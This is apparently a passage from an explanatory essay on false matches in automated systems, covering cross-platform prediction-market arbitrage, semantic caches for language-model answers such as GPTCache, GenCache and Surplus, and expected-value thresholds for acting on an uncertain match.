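The same effect can appear wherever an agent picks the most attractive of many supposedly equivalent options. For example, a faulty rewrite of a database query may run faster because it skips rows that the original returns.

### The record of losses

Nobody appears to have documented an automated trader losing money because of a false match, and the published figures are mostly about profits. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* reports that traders exploiting inconsistent prices made about $40 million on Polymarket in a year, and that the biggest accounts appear to be bots. That total comes from Saguillo and colleagues. Some of the trading they describe happens within a single market, where a trader can buy every outcome for less than a dollar in total without comparing any texts.

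One loss by an automated system had a different cause. In *Day 4*, Marty, an AI agent running on Claude, describes how its trading account shrank from $50 to $6.26 in four days. Marty attributes the loss mainly to a faulty loop that was supposed to close unwanted positions.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that false matches are harmless. Polymarket's trades are public, but Kalshi records positions in its own internal ledger, so an outside researcher would see only the Polymarket half of a bet placed across the two. Traders also have little reason to publish their mistakes.

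### Semantic caches

Errors are easier to count in semantic caches, which store a language model's answers for reuse. The cache typically compares a new question's embedding with those of earlier questions and returns the stored answer to the closest one if it is similar enough. Each reuse, called a hit, saves the time and cost of running the model. A false match gives the user the answer to a different question, while a missed match means the model answers as it would have without a cache.

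#### Similar requests, wrong answers

Chakraborty, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, tested a widely used cache called GPTCache on 10,000 artificial shopping requests that followed one template but named different items and price limits. With a similarity cut-off of 0.95, GPTCache reused a stored answer for 91% of them, and every reused answer was wrong because no two requests were the same. The test doesn't measure how GPTCache handles real repeats, but it shows that a cut-off of 0.95 can accept most requests in which only the item and price limit have changed.

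Their own system, GenCache, stores a small program that builds the answer from the request, for instance by copying the item's name into a search. It produced answers for 98% of the requests, about 2% of them wrong. When the phrasing also varied, it answered 84%, and the error rate rose to 8%. For the request "want a wireless headphone. need it in black", the program searched for an item called "it in black".

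Deleting a program after its first reported error cut the error rates to 0.4% and 4.4%. It also reduced the share of requests that GenCache could answer, to 82% and 68%. GPT-4.1 did most of the marking, and people checked 5% of the answers.

#### Separate checks for separate differences

Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources*, describe a cache that PayPal uses for questions about business data. Questions about active users in the first quarter of 2024 and of 2025 can have a similarity above 0.95, as can questions about revenue growth and revenue decline. So the cache uses similarity only as a first filter, then checks four things separately:

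- whether both questions name the same entities, such as the measure, region and period
- whether they have the same intent, such as looking up a figure or comparing two
- whether one reverses the other, as "growth" and "decline" do
- whether the stored answer is still fresh

The last check is needed because even identical questions can have different answers. "What are the latest sales?" will refer to different figures next month. If any check fails, the cache doesn't reuse the stored answer.

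Rathore and colleagues tested this on 200 questions, 54 of which had an equivalent in the cache. The cache found 47 of the 54 and made no false matches on the other 146. All seven misses were rewordings that fell below the similarity filter's threshold, so they never reached the later checks.

The 146 questions were deliberately difficult, since all of them would have passed the similarity filter. But they tested the kinds of difference the checks were built to catch, and ordinary traffic may contain others. Even for questions like these, the true error rate could be about 2% despite there being no errors in 146.

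Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. A hit took 0.4 seconds on average and a miss 3.4 seconds, so the seven misses added about 21 seconds in total. Suppose a wrong revenue figure wastes an hour of an analyst's time. Counting only time, L is then about 1,200 times G, and the cache should reuse an answer only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be right. This test is too small to show whether the cache meets that standard.

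*SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in marketing data. The requests "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" have a similarity of about 0.96, but DDA and GA4 credit sales to advertisements in incompatible ways. A check on the names of the measures rejects the match.

Chillara and colleagues' system first translates each request into a structured description of what to compute, then generates charts from that description. In the second stage, it reused 83% of its work through exact matches, which require no judgment about meaning. The first stage does require that judgment, because the system matches the requests themselves. It reused an earlier interpretation for 194 of 500 requests based on similarity, and the researchers did not measure how many of those reuses were wrong.

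#### Keeping errors within a budget

An operator may prefer to set an error budget and let the cache adjust itself. The budget is the largest share of all queries that may receive a wrong reused answer, such as 1%. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) describes such a system, called Surplus.

Surplus estimates the risk of each reuse from evidence pooled from groups of paraphrases. It then reuses answers, starting with the safest, as far as the error budget seems to allow. To check its estimates, it runs the model on a random sample of the queries it was about to answer from storage. If it audits 5% of them, each error found suggests that about 19 others reached users (95 ÷ 5). When the estimated errors exceed the budget, it becomes stricter about reuse.

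Cui and colleagues tested three budgets on each of five query streams. Surplus was the only method that stayed within the budget in all 15 combinations. Fixed similarity cut-offs exceeded it by up to ten times. A method that set its cut-off on the first 10% of a stream exceeded it by up to 18 times when the topics later changed. An earlier system, vCache, exceeded it only once, but on three of the streams it used just 12% to 55% of the budget, because it had to gather several results for each stored question before reusing the answer. Surplus reused 40% more answers than vCache on those three streams.

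A small error budget can still allow many of the reused answers to be wrong. On web searches with a budget of 1%, Surplus reused an answer for 6.9% of queries. If its errors had reached 1% of queries, about one in seven of the reused answers would have been wrong. The budget also gives every error the same weight, although a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong film recommendation.

The guarantee limits only the matches that the labels count as errors. On the web searches, Cui and colleagues found that the benchmark's labels accepted matches that human reviewers would have rejected. A cache can therefore stay within its error limit by the labels' count while users see more wrong answers than the limit allows.

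### What to do with an uncertain match

An agent has more options than acting or not acting. The table compares some of them for the invented trader, who is considering 1,000 of the 96-cent bets on one pair of contracts. The match has a 76% chance of being true. If it is, the bets earn $40; if not, they lose $210 on average.

| Response | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Make all 1,000 bets | −$20.00 |
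| Make only 500 | −$10.00 |
| Decline | $0 |
| Look for a separating case, and bet if none turns up | +$5.20 |
| Ask a person who is always right | +$30.40, minus the fee |

Declining is the natural default when L is large and there are many other opportunities. Сhekers shelved a whole tool for matching markets across six platforms because false matches kept its accuracy below 98%.

**Asking a person** is worth at most the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L. A correct answer gains the agent G with probability p if it would otherwise decline, and saves it L with probability 1 − p if it would otherwise act. The trader should therefore pay at most $30.40 for a check that covers 1,000 bets, and at most 3 cents for one that covers a single bet. Agents should save questions to people for large stakes and for matches they will reuse many times.

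People also make mistakes, as Gebele and Matthes's annotator did on the New York temperature contracts. A reviewer who sees both sets of rules and a list of their differences will probably do better than one who sees only two titles and the word "same".

A stronger model can replace the person. In *MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model either answers from stored material or passes the question to a larger model. The combined system nearly matched or slightly exceeded the larger model's accuracy at a lower cost. However, the test drew 5,000 requests from only 768 questions, so the repeats were exact copies and the small model had little chance to make a false match.

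**Looking for a separating case** can change the decision even if the search is unreliable. The table assumes that it exposes half of all false matches and never rejects a true one. If nothing turns up, the probability of a true match rises from 76% to

0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5) = 86%,

which is just above the 84% threshold. If something does turn up, the agent learns what the difference is and can estimate how likely the case is to arise. A trader may also learn which contract is broader, and so which bet is safe. The weak point is the assumed 50%, because nobody appears to have measured how many false matches such a search exposes.

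Limiting the stake shrinks G and L together, so the threshold stays the same and a bad bet is still bad. A smaller stake helps when the estimate of p is doubtful or a total loss would be ruinous. One 96-cent bet that pays nothing wipes out the profit on 24 that succeed. Spreading the money over many pairs gives less protection than it seems to if one misreading affects them all. For example, a trader who overlooked the two New York weather stations would repeat the mistake every day.

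**Making the action reversible** lowers L and therefore the threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues limited GenCache to actions that somebody can undo, such as putting an item in a shopping cart. They also tested it in an agent that diagnoses faults in Microsoft's cloud systems. In three of 298 incidents, a bad cache hit sent the agent to the wrong troubleshooting document. This did no lasting harm because the agent could read data but not apply repairs. If it had been able to make changes, it might have applied a repair to a system that was working.

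Someone has to notice an error before anyone can undo it. A user will probably notice the wrong item in a cart, but an analyst may never notice that a plausible figure is for the wrong quarter. Keeping the original text, query or record after a merge makes later correction possible, and occasional audits like those in Surplus prompt someone to check for errors.

Bets across platforms are hard to reverse. Gebele and Matthes point out that the platforms don't let a trader cancel a yes on one against a no on the other, so the money stays tied up until both contracts settle. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes more generally that equal final payoffs don't guarantee a way to collect early. A trader who discovers a difference in the rules can try to sell both shares, but other traders may have noticed the difference too, and the price may already reflect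 it.

### When a missed match costs more

An agent that misses a match forgoes the gain G. When G is larger than L, the loss from acting on a false match, missing a match is the worse error, so the threshold for acting is below 50%.

A false match often costs less than a missed one when the system only flags the pair for review. Suppose a company receives two differently worded invoices for one delivery. If its system misses the match, the company pays twice. If the system wrongly matches invoices for two separate deliveries, a clerk spends a few minutes checking and one payment arrives late. If a duplicate payment would cost $2,000 and a check takes $10 of the clerk's time, the system should flag any pair with more than about a 0.5% chance of being the same. If the system deleted the second invoice instead of flagging it, a false match would leave a supplier unpaid, so the threshold would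 have to be much higher.

A trader can need a higher threshold for one decision than for another, even with the same pair of contracts. Before betting that the two will resolve alike, the trader needs to be nearly certain that they match. But suppose the trader has a rule against risking more than $10,000 on any one event, and holds $10,000 of yes shares in each contract. If the contracts are equivalent and the event doesn't happen, the trader loses the whole $20,000. So the trader should count them as one event when applying the limit, even if the match is only fairly likely.
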